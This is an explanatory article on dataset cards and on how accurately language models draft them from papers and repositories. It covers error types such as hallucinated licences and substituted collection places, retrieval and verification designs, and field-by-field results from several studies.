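# Accuracy and hallucination in dataset cards drafted by language models

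## What is a dataset card, and what counts as an error in one?

A dataset card is a structured document describing a dataset's content, origin, makers, licence, uses and limits. The datasets are mostly collections of text, images or recordings that people use to train and test machine-learning models. Each field in a card covers one item, such as the licence, the number of examples or the people who labelled them. Some writers call the document a "data card" or "datasheet", and the equivalent for a trained model is a model card. Many dataset makers never fill one in. Since 2023 researchers have had language models draft cards from papers, code repositories and samples of the data, and have checked the drafts for mistakes.

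In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) based their datasheets on those used in the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They wrote several dozen questions in seven groups, covering a dataset from the motives for creating it to its maintenance after release, and worded them to discourage simple yes-or-no answers. They spread the legal and ethical questions across the groups because product teams tended to avoid them when they were grouped together.

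Gebru and colleagues stated that making a datasheet is "not intended to be automated". They intended it partly as an exercise for the dataset's makers, who should read all the questions before collecting any data and may change their plans as a result. A draft that a language model writes after the data has been collected cannot serve that purpose. The objection is weaker when the person filling in the card did not make the dataset, since it is already too late to change its design.

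That situation arises on Hugging Face, a platform where people publish and download models and datasets. In *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) describe how they built the platform's card template. They note that the people who add a dataset may not be its original curators and may lack direct access to the information, so they filled the empty template with the words "More Information Needed" to invite anyone who knew to supply it. They also intended the community to be able to keep correcting the card, unlike a published paper, because relying on an out-of-date card can cause harm.

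In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe 24 months of work at Google with 12 teams on 22 cards. They identified 31 themes, including funding, upstream sources, labelling and known biases. They paid particular attention to a card's readers, many of whom are reviewers or subject experts who will never use the dataset but decide whether others may. In one case, a team had labelled people in 30,000 images by perceived gender and age, and internal reviewers asked for a card. The card listed nearly 40% of the age labels as "unknown". The reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable and asked the team how it had applied the label.

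Other readers have narrower decisions to make. A developer checks the licence to see whether a company may use the data commercially or share a modified version. A researcher wants to know whether the people in the data resemble those a model will be applied to. Gebru and colleagues also list policy makers, consumer advocates and the people whose information is in the dataset as readers. On Hugging Face, some fields also work as machine-readable metadata. According to the platform's guide, *Dataset Cards*, visitors can filter datasets by this metadata, and a licence entered with a recognised keyword appears on the dataset's page. A wrong entry in these fields can mislead people who never open the full card.

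### Where the answer to a field can be found

Anyone with the files can find some answers in the data itself by counting the examples, listing the columns and measuring the splits, which are the portions set aside for training and testing. Pushkarna and colleagues regard such statistical and operational details as suitable for automation because a program can produce more accurate or precise results than a person. According to an older Hugging Face guide, *Create a dataset card*, the loading software returns an error if the card's metadata include a number of examples that does not match the dataset.

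The writer has to find the dataset's authors, funders, licence and citation in a document, usually the paper that introduced the dataset or the README file in its repository. The main risk is mistaking a sentence about something else for one about the dataset. Documents can disagree with each other, and people also make errors when they record licences by hand.

Only the makers of a dataset know some of the answers, unless they wrote them down. These include why they excluded certain material, whether the people in the data consented and could later withdraw, and how much the crowdworkers earned. *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) has a separate section for the demographics of annotators, the people who label the data. Pushkarna and colleagues call the human decisions and assumptions behind a dataset "unobservable".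 Their teams found questions about these the hardest to answer, and the answers are difficult to automate unless an organisation already has standard terms or procedures.

A field can fall on different sides of these lines in different datasets. A careful reader can find the annotators' ages only if the makers reported them in the paper. Gebru and colleagues point out that when data is scraped from the web, the makers may have had no way to learn who the people in it were. For sensitive information, the template in Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook* has one list for data that the makers collected on purpose and another for what someone could infer from the rest. A column headed "religion" is visible in the files, but it takes judgement to assess whether someone could work out a person's religion from other columns.

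Templates also differ in which fields they require. The AI Alliance, a consortium of companies and research institutions, requires a description of the source data and of the people or systems that produced it, but makes funding and annotations optional. A blank field may therefore be an error under one template and acceptable under another, which makes studies that used different templates harder to compare.

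### What people fill in, and what they leave empty

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) provides the best data on how people write dataset cards. It covers all 24,065 dataset repositories on Hugging Face as of 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card file, but 6,578 of the files were empty. That left 7,433 repositories, or 30.9%, with any content in their cards. These repositories accounted for 95.0% of all downloads.

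Yang and colleagues then looked for the five sections of the template and checked whether each had text in it.

| Section of the Hugging Face template | Typical fields | Share of cards with the section filled |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset Description | summary, supported tasks, languages | 46% |
| Dataset Structure | example, columns, splits | 34% |
| Dataset Creation | reasons for making it, sources, annotators, sensitive information | 15% |
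| Considerations for Using the Data | social impact, biases, limitations | 8% |
| Additional Information | curators, licence, citation | 58% |

The empty sections are largely those that call on the makers' own knowledge. If one counts the repositories with no card at all, roughly one dataset in forty had any text on social impact, biases or limitations. Popularity makes a large difference to coverage: 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five sections filled, against 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads. Even in the top 100, however, the section on considerations made up just 2.1% of the text, while description and structure together took about 70%. (In their discussion Yang and colleagues turn this 2% into a share of cards that contain the section, which does not fit the 8% in their own appendix.)

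They also asked five doctoral students in AI fields to rate 150 randomly chosen cards from 0 to 5. Dataset descriptions scored highest, at 2.92. Explanations of how the makers had processed the data scored 1.21, and guidance on using the dataset scored 1.14. The raters judged how well each card covered a subject, so a fluent, detailed but false statement could have scored well.

The whole analysis has the same limit, because a program that looks for headings and text beneath them measures only whether an answer is present. A language model can put text under every heading in seconds, so the human baseline for coverage is very easy to beat. There is less evidence on how often the entries in human-written cards are true. Pushkarna and colleagues followed the work of more than 18 card writers and found that they tended to copy a finished card for a similar dataset and edit it. This produced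 "identical but inaccurate responses", and errors in the original passed into the copies. The researchers did not report how many entries were wrong. We cannot assume that a card is accurate because a person wrote it, or that a machine draft is an improvement because it is longer.

The figures are also old. The number of datasets on the platform was doubling every 18 weeks in early 2023, so most of the cards there now are probably newer than the study.

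### Four wrong entries

To separate the kinds of error, suppose a research group has published a dataset of reviews by ferry passengers, each labelled as favourable or unfavourable. A language model drafts the card from two source documents, the group's paper and the README, without access to the data files. The card has ten fields. Six of the entries are correct and supported by the documents, and the other four are wrong.

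| Field | Entry in the draft | Correct entry | Origin of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use | CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids it | The README gives the dataset's licence, but the model used the paper's |
| Annotators' nationality | Norwegian | Not stated | Neither document mentions nationality |
| Source of the data | More Information Needed | A travel website and an older collection of complaints | The model missed a passage in the paper |
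| Size | 48,000 reviews | 45,000 reviews | The makers removed 3,000 reviews and left the documents unchanged |

Accuracy is the share of entries judged correct. An entry of "not stated" counts as correct if the source documents don't contain the information. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot applied this rule in *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024), when they tested GPT-3.5 and Flan-UL2 on 12 papers describing scientific datasets. The ferry card has an accuracy of six out of ten.

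The figure of 48,000 counts as an error only if the person scoring the card knows the dataset's current size. Evaluators judge a draft against a reference card, the version they treat as correct, so the score depends on how they made that card. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues wrote their reference descriptions by hand from the same papers that the models read. Against a reference card made that way, 48,000 would count as correct and the ferry card's accuracy would rise to seven out of ten, because finding the mistake requires counting what is in the dataset.

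An entry is faithful if the text given to the model supports it, even if it is no longer true of the dataset, so the outdated figure is faithful. An entry can also be true but unfaithful, because a model may correctly recall a fact from its training that nothing in the documents supports. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues checked faithfulness only for answers they had already marked as incorrect, so their count of unfaithful answers leaves out correct answers that the model guessed or recalled from training without support in the documents.

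An entry that the source documents do not support is a hallucination. The ferry card has two, and they call for different checks. The false licence is an intrinsic hallucination, a false entry built from material in the documents. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found the same error in papers that contained little about the data's licence but did include licensing information for the publication itself. The models confused the two. A reviewer who searches the paper for "CC BY 4.0" will find it and may conclude that the entry is right, so the reviewer has to read the surrounding sentence to check what the licence covers.

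The Norwegian annotators are an extrinsic hallucination, an entry with no basis in the source documents. Searching those documents for "Norwegian" finds nothing, or perhaps only the language of some reviews. The model should have abstained, which means reporting that the documents do not give the information. Some guides for human writers already ask for this with personal details. The organisers of GEM, a benchmark for systems that generate text, tell card writers to include what annotators have reported about themselves, not to infer it, and otherwise to state that it is unknown. The wording of an abstention also matters, because Pushkarna and colleagues found that people wrote "N/A" when they were unsure, while readers wanted to know whether information was irrelevant, withheld or unknown.

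Abstention can also be an error. In the ferry card, "More Information Needed" would be a sound entry for the nationality of the annotators, but it is wrong for the source of the data, because the makers named both sources in their paper. A faithfulness check will miss this error because the placeholder contains no claim about the dataset to compare with the text. The evaluator therefore also needs to measure completeness, which is the share of fields filled in the reference card that the draft also fills, correctly or not. The reference card fills every field except nationality, nine in all, and the draft fills eight of those nine. Its completeness is 89%, much higher than its accuracy of 60%, because the false licence and the outdated size both count as filled.

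Completeness also doesn't measure omissions within a field. If the model had named the travel website but left out the older collection of complaints, the source field would still have counted as filled, and completeness would have been 100%. But the older collection may have its own restrictions that apply to anyone who uses the new dataset. To notice the omission, an evaluator has to check each source in the reference card against the model's entry.

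## How does a language model draft a card from papers and repositories?

To draft a card, a language model answers a series of questions about the dataset. For each question, the system gives the model a prompt containing the question, text from the source documents and any instructions. The source documents are long compared with the card's entries. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, collected hundreds of dataset cards whose papers averaged 5,741 words and whose README files averaged 975. The licence may take up one sentence, while the account of how people labelled the data may run through several sections.

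Many language models available in 2023 could not process a whole paper at once, so the early systems relied on retrieval, which means selecting the passages to show the model for a given field of the card. The designs differ mainly in how they select passages and in whether a later step checks the answer.

### A chain of prompts for each field

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues split each paper into passages and use an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They do the same with a question, such as who funded the dataset, and retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

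Tables need separate treatment because their figures are hard to interpret without the caption and surrounding discussion. The system searches the paper using the table's caption, gives the model the table and the passages it finds, and has the model explain the table in sentences. It then adds this explanation to the passages that later searches can retrieve. One drawback is that the supposed source text now includes the model's own writing, so if the model misreads the table, the mistake will look like evidence from the paper at every later step.

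Scientific fields also use different terms for the same thing, such as data "collection" and data "acquisition". Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that these inconsistencies made the model's answers less accurate. Their system finds which of several terms a paper uses most and adjusts the questions to match.

Each field then has its own chain of prompts. One of the 12 papers in their test describes a set of whole-body PET/CT scans, which combine a map of the body's metabolism with an X-ray image, in which people had marked the tumours by hand. To describe the annotators, the system takes these steps:

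1. It searches the paper with a question about the annotation team and gives the model the closest passages, with an instruction to answer from them alone. This is an in-context prompt.
2. It searches again, using the model's first answer as the query, and has the model improve the answer with whatever the search finds. It repeats this refinement until new passages no longer help.
3. It gives the model the refined answer and a list of categories, and the model classifies the team as internal, external or a crowdworking service.
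4. If the answer is a crowdworking service, the chain can continue with questions about the workers' conditions.

The refinement step exists because papers often scatter the details of a process. An answer that names a hospital or a profession will match other passages that mention the same one, even if they have little in common with the original question. This can also spread an early mistake. If the first answer describes the people who took the scans instead of those who marked the tumours, the second search will look for more about the wrong team.

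For funding, the chain uses a fourth type of prompt. An in-context prompt first produces a sentence about the funders, and a parsing prompt turns it into a list of names so the system can ask about each one separately. Another in-context prompt looks for grant numbers. The chain also classifies each funder as public, private or mixed, which papers rarely state. For this step, Giner-Miguelez and colleagues deliberately give the model no passages and let it answer from its training, reasoning that funders are usually well-known institutions. Such an entry counts as a hallucination even when it is true, and readers cannot tell it apart from entries drawn from the paper unless the card marks it.

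Giner-Miguelez and colleagues tested complete chains, so the 81% accuracy of GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) does not show which steps helped. Nearly all the unfaithful answers they examined were intrinsic hallucinations, made from text in the paper, and they partly credit retrieval for this. That is plausible, since a model given a relevant-looking passage is less likely to invent one, but they did not test a version without retrieval. They left verification steps to future work. Their published tool does use a small classifier to report whether each answer contains the kind of information the field calls for, such as the demographics of the people who gathered the data. The classifier can detect missing information but does not check whether an answer is true.

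### Searching with a made-up answer

CardGen, a system built by Liu and colleagues, fills in a dataset card by answering 21 questions based on the Hugging Face template. Each prompt assigns the model a role: "data analyst" for languages and known limitations, "legal advisor" for the licence, and "data manager" for most other fields.

Liu and colleagues worded some of the questions to discourage invention. They ask only for demographic information that annotators reported themselves, and they tell the model to avoid assumptions about the identity of the people who produced the source text. Other questions leave more room for invention. On social impact, the model has to "explore" the dataset's role in advancing technology and enhancing quality of life, which it could do at length even if the paper doesn't discuss the subject. For contributions, it has to thank a GitHub user for adding the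 dataset, although a paper is unlikely to name that person.

Suppose CardGen has to fill in the source field for the dataset of ferry reviews. The model first breaks the question into smaller ones, such as where the reviews came from and how the makers selected them. It then receives only the section headings of the paper and the README, and picks the sections most likely to contain the answer. Next it makes up an answer to each smaller question from its general knowledge, perhaps that the reviews come from a travel website and cover the past ten years.

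CardGen uses this pseudo answer only as the search query, because an invented answer may resemble the wording of the real one more closely than a question does. The search returns eight passages from the chosen sections and four from elsewhere in the documents, in case the model chose the wrong sections. The model then answers the original question from these twelve passages, and CardGen joins all the answers into a card.

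A pseudo answer could also lead the search to the wrong passage. If the model guesses that the ferry dataset has a CC BY 4.0 licence, the passage closest to that guess may well be the one that gives the paper's own licence.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of several of these steps, but only on model cards. CardGen drafts dataset cards the same way, using different questions, so the findings probably carry over in part, although nobody has shown how far.

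Choosing sections before searching made little difference. GPT-3.5 rated how useful the retrieved text was for answering the question, a measure called context precision that runs from 0 to 100. Compared with a single search of the whole documents, choosing sections first raised context precision by 0.64 points when GPT-3.5 was also the drafting model, by 1.09 with Llama 2 70B and by 1.49 with Mistral 7B, but lowered it by 1.56 with Llama 2 7B. A related measure, context relevance, rose for all four models, by 0.17 to 0.73 points. Liu and colleagues consider this a marginal but consistent improvement. The differences in context precision are so small that the step may have had no real effect on it.

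The pseudo answers had a larger effect. The table shows how faithful the answers to five model card questions were to the retrieved passages, again as judged by GPT-3.5. The last column is for final answers that Llama 2 70B wrote from the same passages.

| Question | GPT-3.5, no pseudo answers | GPT-3.5, with pseudo answers | Llama 2 70B writes the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 75.18 | 81.93 | 73.84 |
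| Description | 75.00 | 79.30 | 63.99 |
| Direct use | 40.61 | 41.23 | 14.61 |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 48.95 | 46.42 | 24.28 |
| Summary of results | 71.45 | 72.66 | 47.50 |

Pseudo answers raised faithfulness on four of the five questions and lowered it on the fifth, bias. Only the summary and the description gained more than about a point. Liu and colleagues suggest that some pseudo answers contained unrelated material, which led the system to retrieve unrelated text. The bias question may be especially prone to this because a model can make the same generic guess about the biases of almost any system.

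Changing the model that wrote the final answer had a much larger effect, between 8 and 27 points. On these figures, choosing a better model should come before refining the search.

They also tried using the retrieved passages as the entry, with no writing step. GPT-3.5 compared these passages with its own written answers and judged the written answers easier to understand 94.4% of the time. The written answers averaged 201 words, and the passages averaged 614. These figures don't measure accuracy, and the raw passages are safer in one respect because they contain only what is in the documents.

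CardGen prompts the model to keep closely to the retrieved text, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations remain possible. Better retrieval would not remove them all. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes MCTidy, which only reorganises the text of an existing model card, so the model already has everything it needs. Across 48 model cards, 10.1% of the sections still contained hallucinated content, typically in non-technical areas.

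### Three drafts and an editor

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a longer process to write the reference cards for a test of other models. It matched 2,541 papers with the GitHub repository and the Hugging Face page for the same model or dataset, and built each card from all three. The tested models received only the paper.

A reference card may need information that isn't in the paper. *MOLE* (2025), a study of metadata extraction, covers 52 papers about datasets and marks whether each item is in the paper or would have to be found on the web. Its example is the licence, which may be missing from the paper but available through the dataset's link. Zhang and colleagues found that 27% to 31% of fields in the reference cards for datasets, depending on the editing model, combined evidence from more than one source.

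In the first step, retrieval, Zhang and colleagues divide the documents into chunks of about 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) and extend each chunk to the end of a sentence. They use a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, as the retriever instead of an embedding search. The model goes through every chunk, scores its relevance to each field from 0 to 4 and selects matching items from a fixed list.

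To choose this model, they had two experts label chunks from ten randomly chosen entries and kept the 276 decisions on which both agreed. The model's top match was correct 63.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% and 11.5% for two specialised ranking models, which score how similar a passage is to a question. Similarity is evidently a poor guide to whether a passage belongs in a field, yet CardGen and the prompt chains both depend on it. Leaving out the passages that the experts disagreed about makes all the models look somewhat better. Even so, the best retriever's top five matches included only 46.9% of the correct ones.

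Three small models, OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then each write a draft from the retrieved chunks. They are instructed to describe only the model or dataset that the paper introduces and to ignore earlier ones mentioned for comparison. For every item, they must also give a verbatim quotation as evidence, a confidence level and the source document.

The three models' drafts were especially similar on fields such as ethical considerations, where the documents often contained little or nothing and the models used similar placeholder text. Agreement in those fields mostly reflected missing information in the documents, so it does not show that an entry is reliable.

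A larger model from a different family acts as the editor. It compares the three drafts with the original chunks, discards claims about the wrong system, and writes a final entry of one to three sentences. For example, in a model card for Bread, a system that brightens dark photographs, the editor combined a draft on robustness that covered only the comparison with rival systems with another that covered only the effect of removing components.

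Zhang and colleagues ran two editors, and both usually selected a single draft instead of merging several. GPT-OSS-20B did so for 94.9% of entries and Mistral-3-14B-Instruct for 80.0%. With both editors, about 64% of the selected drafts came from Qwen2.5-7B and fewer than 8% from Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that this third generator added little.

Two annotators rated the edited cards 0.65 to 0.83 points higher than an unedited draft on a five-point scale. The unedited draft was the longest of the three but not necessarily the best, so some of the gain could have come from picking a better draft rather than correcting it. Zhang and colleagues did not separate the two effects or measure the effect of the required quotations.

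The choice of editor also affected how often a field stayed empty. In the dataset cards, Mistral marked 8.1% of fields as not provided and GPT-OSS-20B marked 20.3%. Both had the same drafts and documents, so at least one editor was often wrong about whether the information was missing. Zhang and colleagues used both sets of cards as reference cards and averaged the results.

### Do quotations and extra checks reduce errors?

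Asking for a quotation makes an entry easier to check, but a genuine quotation may still fail to support the entry. Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *AtlasNLP* when they extracted information about language datasets from research papers, including the countries each dataset represents. They did not draft whole cards, but the country is a typical card entry and they checked it closely.

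Their first system used GPT-4o-mini and recorded a page and a quotation as evidence. People audited 400 records and judged the country wrong in 187 of them. The model had often inferred the country from the authors' affiliations, the language of the data or a passing mention. For example, a sentence about a university in Germany can be quoted accurately from the paper without showing that the people in the dataset are German.

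In response, Nwatu and colleagues tightened the rules so that a country counted as explicit only if the paper connected it directly to the dataset's content, participants, sources or collection. The dataset's language alone was not enough. They reran the extraction with GPT-5.4-mini, which both collected and verified the evidence. Of the 187 wrong attributions, 177 no longer appeared among the explicit entries. In another 98 cases, human reviewers had found no country that the paper supported, and the new system correctly abstained in 97 of them.

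These results probably overstate the benefit of the verification step. Nwatu and colleagues changed the rules and the model at the same time, and they measured the improvement on the same records that had shown them what to fix. They also counted a wrong entry as repaired once it was removed, even if the paper named the right country and the system still failed to report it. A separate comparison of the remaining entries is more reassuring. For 225 records that also appeared in a collection compiled by people, that collection supported 94.7% of the system's country assignments. Only 18.2% of all the records ended up with an explicit country, but that is not in itself a fault, because many papers do not give one.

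A study of whether checks help across a whole card has to count the correct entries they remove as well as the false ones. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this. It uses Croissant, a machine-readable format for much of the information in a dataset card. Ten of the format's 30 fields cover basic items such as name and licence. The other 20 cover responsible use, including how people collected and labelled the data and what biases it has.

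They compared four multi-step designs with a single pass, in which the model receives the whole paper and fills all 30 fields at once. The single-pass prompt forbids outside knowledge, defines every field with examples, and instructs the model to leave a field empty if the paper lacks the information. The table gives the results on 88 test papers. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises wrong entries and entries in fields that should be empty. The last column covers only the 20 fields on responsible use.

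| Design | How it fills the fields | Score with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fields left empty although the paper has the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | One request with the whole paper | 0.709 | 2.4% |
| ReAct | The model decides its own next step, such as searching the paper or looking up the dataset online | 0.652 | 13.4% |
| Parallel specialists | Five requests with the whole paper, each for one group of fields | 0.647 | 10.9% |
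| Triage and critique | The whole paper, with a quotation for each entry, a second attempt at some empty fields and a final check of quotations | 0.624 | 14.8% |
| Locator-extractor | Five requests, each with selected passages only | 0.566 | 12.9% |

The single pass also scored highest with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although with Gemini it beat the best multi-step design by only 0.008. The multi-step designs cost 1.2 to 7.8 times as much per paper.

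The locator-extractor is the closest of the five to the older retrieval systems, and it did worst with Sonnet 4.6. Its most common error was an incomplete answer, as one would expect if some relevant passages never reached the model. Arda and colleagues also found that paper length had no measurable effect on the single-pass scores. The original reason for retrieval largely no longer applies when a current model reads a single paper. It may still apply to a large repository, which can contain far more text than a paper.

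The three remaining designs gave the model the whole paper, so selective reading does not explain their losses. Dividing the fields among separate requests caused some of these losses. Arda and colleagues examined 13 fields that the parallel specialists had wrongly left empty, and for five of them another specialist had put the information under a different field. A model that fills all the fields in one request can detect that an answer belongs in a different field.

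Triage and critique has the most safeguards of any design. Its prompt instructs the model to fill a field only if the paper explicitly discusses the subject. The last step deletes long entries on responsible use if the system cannot find their quotations in the paper. This design left more documented fields empty than any other, which Arda and colleagues attribute to its caution. The score also penalises unsupported entries, so any it prevented were not enough to offset the empty fields. The result does not show the effect of the quotation check alone, because the design differs from the single pass in several other ways.

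The comparison may favour the single pass, because the reference answers began as single-pass drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which people then corrected. But the single pass still came out ahead when Arda and colleagues made new reference answers for ten papers, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4. The order of the systems also stayed nearly the same on the 376 entries where annotators had replaced the draft with their own answer.

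The other reason is that the reference answers include only what the paper states, while three of the multi-step designs could fill some fields from Hugging Face or other outside records. A correct licence from the dataset's page could therefore count as an error. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the parallel specialists used only the paper and also scored lower.

The two 2026 studies are compatible if the value of a quotation check depends on the field of the card. One sentence can often confirm a country or a licence, and a false entry can do real harm, so it makes sense to delete the entry when no sentence supports it. But a description of how the makers cleaned their data may draw on several parts of a paper, with no single sentence supporting all of it. Deleting that entry because it lacks a matching quotation can remove a correct answer.

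## Which fields do models get right, and where do they misstate sources and people?

Language models rarely get a dataset's authors wrong, but they make many mistakes about where and when its makers obtained the data. In a detailed test of whole cards, Giner-Miguelez and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Google's Flan-UL2 describe datasets from 12 papers published between 2021 and 2023, six in *Scientific Data* and six in *Data in Brief*. The datasets cover subjects such as handwriting, skin cancer, mosquitoes and Twitter users' opinions about vaccines.

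Both journals publish data papers, peer-reviewed articles devoted to describing a dataset. This probably made the test easier than many real cases, because a paper that introduces both a dataset and a new method may spend only a few paragraphs on the data.

At least two of the researchers worked on each reference description, settling disagreements in meetings. At least two also compared the models' answers with it. The same group therefore designed the system, wrote the references and marked the results. They had also refined their questions based on how well the models answered them. If they used any of the 12 test papers for this, the scores are somewhat too high.

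### Twelve papers, field by field

GPT-3.5 had an overall accuracy of 81.21% and Flan-UL2 had 69.13%. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues calculated these figures by sorting 23 fields into seven groups, averaging the fields in each group and then averaging the groups. A plain average of GPT-3.5's fields is 80.8%, so the grouping makes little difference. However, GPT-3.5's accuracy on individual fields varied widely, from 8.33% for the licence to 100% for the authors.

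The table lists the other 22 fields, ordered by GPT-3.5's accuracy. The "unfaithful" columns give the share of answers that were both wrong and judged by the evaluators to be untrue to the paper.

| Field | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-3.5 unfaithful | Flan-UL2 correct | Flan-UL2 unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Funding | 100% | 0% | 91.67% | 0% |
| Plans for withdrawing the dataset | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
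| Collection team | 100% | 0% | 66.67% | 0% |
| Labelling process | 100% | 0% | 45.45% | 0% |
| Annotators | 100% | 0% | 90.91% | 0% |
| Recommended uses | 91.67% | 0% | 72.73% | 0% |
| Maintenance | 91.67% | 0% | 66.67% | 0% |
| Files and attributes | 91.67% | 0% | 91.67% | 0% |
| Statistics | 91.67% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Collection process | 91.67% | 0% | 83.33% | 0% |
| Sensitive content | 91.67% | 0% | 72.73% | 0% |
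| Purpose | 90.91% | 0% | 91.67% | 0% |
| Machine-learning tests of the dataset | 83.33% | 0% | 50% | 16.67% |
| Splits | 83.33% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Labelling tools | 83.33% | 0% | 83.33% | 0% |
| Bias | 83.33% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Privacy | 83.33% | 0% | 83.33% | 0% |
| Access links | 58.33% | 16.67% | 41.67% | 0% |
| Data source and equipment | 50% | 16.67% | 41.67% | 0% |
| Place and time of collection | 41.67% | 8.33% | 41.67% | 8.33% |
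| Validation of labels | 41.67% | 25% | 33.33% | 0% |

(For GPT-3.5 on recommended uses, the published figure is 91.97%, which no number of correct answers out of 12 can produce. The average for that group of fields fits 91.67%.)

Most scores are based on 12 answers and a few on 11, so one paper changes a field's score by about 8 percentage points. GPT-3.5 got the authors right in all 12 papers, but the place and time of collection in only five. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the papers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) would be about 74% to 100% for the authors and about 15% to 72% for place and time.

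Smaller gaps between fields are much less reliable. The scores for annotators (100%) and labelling tools (83.33%) differ by two papers, and another dozen papers could easily reverse their order. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than the result for any single field, because GPT-3.5 scored higher on 15 of the 22 fields and tied on five.

Counting the licence, GPT-3.5 gave 53 wrong answers, 36 of them in its five weakest fields: the licence, access links, sources and equipment, place and time, and validation of labels. All 13 of its unfaithful answers, meaning false answers that the paper did not support, were also in those fields. Flan-UL2 gave 86 wrong answers, but the evaluators judged only four of them unfaithful. GPT-3.5 was therefore more accurate but also more likely to give an unfaithful answer, which Giner-Miguelez and colleagues put down to overconfidence.

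Both models scored below 60% on the same five fields, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the papers or the questions. Retrieval could also be a cause, because both models answered from passages the same search selected, and missing a relevant passage would have lowered both models' scores.

A model can score high by reading the paper well or by correctly reporting that it found nothing. Knowing how often data papers give the information helps distinguish the two. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, estimated this for 4,041 papers from the same two journals. They ran their prompt chains with GPT-3.5 and used their tool's classifier to identify the answers that contained the information.

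By this count, 97.4% of the papers describe how the makers collected the data and 97.2% recommend uses for it, so GPT-3.5's score of 91.67% on each of those fields must come mostly from reading the papers correctly. Only 17 of the 4,041 papers (0.42%) include any policy on maintaining, correcting or withdrawing the dataset, so the high scores for maintenance and withdrawal must come mostly from correctly declining to answer. Declining is useful because an invented promise to fix errors would mislead readers, but these scores are little evidence of how well the model would report a real policy.

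A draft might improve on existing funding records. In the larger study, text analysis of the acknowledgements found funding information for more papers than the publishers' metadata listed it for. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues do not report how accurately the analysis identified funders.

### Affiliations, publication dates and other substitutes

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues traced several of the errors to information in the paper that resembled the correct answer. When a paper did not clearly describe the source of the data, the models tended to give the authors' affiliations as the place of collection and the publication date as the time of collection.

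Suppose the ferry dataset was made at a university in Hamburg and its paper came out in 2024, but no source records which routes the reviews cover or when passengers posted them. The card should list the place and period as "not stated". A card that gives "Hamburg, 2024" instead looks well documented, but it could lead someone studying ferries in Greece to reject a suitable dataset, or someone else to treat ten-year-old complaints as recent.

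The models made a similar mistake about label validation, which means checking the annotators' work, for example by having two people label the same items and measuring how often they agree. When a paper left this out, as papers often do, the models tended to report how the makers had validated the dataset as a whole, such as by training a machine-learning model on it. A reader of the card could conclude that someone had checked the labels when nobody had.

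The layout of the journals may add to the confusion. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues point out in the larger study that *Data in Brief* asks authors where they collected the data or "where the data are stored (typically your affiliation)". The same entry can therefore hold either a place of collection or a university address. In *Scientific Data*, information about label validation is nearly always in the Technical Validation section, which often also includes machine-learning tests of the dataset. A search for passages about validation will tend to return both.

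These cases suggest that a model is most likely to answer wrongly when the paper lacks the answer but contains a plausible substitute. Every paper has affiliations and a publication date, and most have a licence of their own. Few contain anything like a plan for withdrawing the dataset, and GPT-3.5 handled that field correctly for all 12 papers. This explanation also fits the finding that practically all the hallucinations examined were intrinsic, but 12 papers are too few to establish it. A direct test would be to delete the affiliations and publication dates from the papers, ask the same questions again and count how often the model now abstains.

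But substitution may not explain most of the errors. The evaluators judged only one of GPT-3.5's seven wrong answers about place and time to be unfaithful, and two of its six wrong answers about sources and equipment. A wrong answer can be faithful if it is incomplete or if the model abstained when the paper contained the information, and the published scores do not separate these cases. The evaluators may also have disagreed about whether an affiliation copied correctly from the paper counts as unfaithful.

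Incomplete answers are a likely cause of errors in the sources and equipment field. The field asks for both the origin of the data and the instruments or software used to collect it, so a model can omit any of several details. The larger study found at least some of this information in 96.1% of papers. A model that fails on half the papers is therefore probably missing or misstating information that they contain, and fixing that requires something other than telling it to abstain more often.

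### Annotators and the people in the data

GPT-3.5 scored 100% on both fields about the people who made the dataset (the collection team and the annotators). Each field covers what kind of team it was, for example whether the makers labelled the data themselves or hired crowdworkers, and who its members were, including demographic details such as age, gender and native language. The perfect scores are weak evidence that the model describes team members accurately, because papers almost never include this information, and "not stated" counts as correct when they don't.

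In the larger study, only 3.91% of the papers profile the collection team, and only 3.56% of those with an annotation process profile the annotators. These profiles often come from the author information and give little more than an affiliation and a job level. About 88% of the collection teams were internal, meaning the authors or their close collaborators. On these figures, a program that always output "internal team, no demographics stated", whatever the paper, would be right for more than 80% of collection teams.

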